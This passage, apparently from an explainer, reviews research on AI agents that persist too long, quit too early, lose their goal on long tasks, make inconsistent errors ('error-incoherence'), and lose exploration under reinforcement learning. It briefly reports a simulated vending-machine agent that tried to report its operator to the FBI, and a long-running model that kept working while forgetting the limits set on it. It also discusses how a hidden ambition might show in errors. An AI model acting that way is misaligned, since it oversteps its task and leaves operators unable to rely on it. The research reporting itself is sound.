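This resembles the human sunk-cost effect, but the explanation may be different. People's attachment to a failing plan often depends on having chosen it. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu described identical work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and found no reliable difference. The prompt also told the agent to continue from where it had left off, which, when the earlier work had reached a dead end, amounted to telling it to persist with that work. Much of the effect could therefore come from the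 agent following instructions or continuing the pattern in the text.

A model can avoid the sunk-cost fallacy when researchers describe the situation in words. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave the model gpt-oss-120B written scenarios that sometimes mentioned an earlier investment. The mention made virtually no difference to the model's choices, whereas it shifts human choices by about 35 percentage points. But the scenarios stated outright that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. In a real search, an agent has to work that out and then act on it, and Zhang and colleagues' results show that an agent may work it out and still not stop.

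### Agents that stop too soon or lose the goal

Models can also abandon a good idea too early. In 2025, Yue Wang and colleagues studied reasoning models that jumped from one approach to another without developing any of them. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line of thought that could have led to the right answer. Making the models less likely to switch approaches improved their accuracy without further training. The best time to switch therefore varies from problem to problem, as the best time to leave a bush varies for a feeding bird. The same model may persist too long with a broken search tool and give up too soon on a promising proof.

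Longer work gives an agent more opportunities to lose track of its goal. In a test published in February 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a vending-machine business for months of simulated time. Every model had runs that went wrong, for example because it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. In one run, a model that believed it had closed the business treated the continuing daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Also in 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues catalogued failures in groups of cooperating agents, including repeating finished steps, forgetting earlier conversation, and stopping before the work was complete.

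Both studies used models that are now well out of date, but the problem remains. OpenAI found in 2026 that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Its long-running model could persist with a task while forgetting the limits on how to do it, which an outside observer would find hard to distinguish from a decision to ignore them. Training the model specifically to remember its instructions helped it stay within them for longer.

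### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a system had an ambition of its own, it should tend to fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI errors look like this or are mostly haphazard. They ran models many times on the same task and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always outputs 7 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

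The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent but about as accurate.

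Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, variance accounted for a smaller share of errors in larger models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected statistically, but an agent can't do this with actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

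Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The most detailed criticism, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the measure reflects how inconsistent a model's errors are, not how many it makes. A model that is almost always right can score very high because its few errors are inconsistent, and it may still be extremely good at pursuing a goal. The critic also argues that in most of the comparisons by model size, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

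The finding about length is stronger than the one about size, but it may arise because some questions allow a long argument to reach more different answers than a short one can. The tests would also reveal a hidden ambition only if it affected the answers, and a system that wanted influence would gain nothing by getting a chemistry question wrong. Hägele and colleagues note that they measured tasks with well-defined correct results, and that systematic error could dominate if developers trained a model towards a badly chosen goal.

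### When training removes the alternatives

Persisting after a failure helps most if the next attempt is different. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce the variety of a model's attempts, because it makes whatever has worked more likely. Suppose a model uses two methods, A and B, equally often. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%. If each round of training multiplies the odds of choosing A over B by 60/50, or 1.2, the model will use A 86% of the time after ten rounds and 99% after 25.

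The trained model then has little chance of solving a problem that only B can solve. If B always works on that problem, the original model would almost certainly solve it within ten attempts, while the trained model would have about a 10% chance. It may keep trying for as long as the harness allows, but it will mostly repeat A.

In 2025, Ganqu Cui and colleagues measured this loss of variety in language models trained on mathematics and programming. They tracked entropy, a number that is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and zero when it always chooses the same one. Without countermeasures, entropy fell sharply early in training, and performance then levelled off. The two were related by

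R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and set of problems. The model gains performance by using up entropy, so once H reaches zero, R can't rise above b − a however long training continues.

Cui and colleagues traced most of the fall in entropy to a small share of words that were already likely and that training strongly reinforced. They tried two methods, either leaving some of these words out of the updates or penalizing large changes to their probabilities. Entropy stayed higher, and the better method raised average scores by about 2 points in a model with 7 billion weights and 6 points in one with 32 billion.

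Other remedies also encourage exploration. A 2025 training method called DAPO lets unlikely words gain probability faster, which raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 36 to 38. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues found that exploration improved when they rewarded a group of attempts if at least one succeeded, because a model could then gain by trying something unusual.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new ways to solve problems. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models solved more problems than their untrained versions when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had very many. Nvidia researchers reported the same year that much longer training, with safeguards against losing variety in the model's answers, let a model solve some problems that its original version never solved. Training therefore seems to reduce exploration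 often, but not inevitably.

Training can make models less varied even though Hägele and colleagues found so much inconsistency on long tasks, because entropy measures variation in the choice of each word, while they measured variation in the final outcomes of many attempts. A model can take nearly the same approach every time and still make a different mistake at step 40, which leads each attempt to a different outcome.
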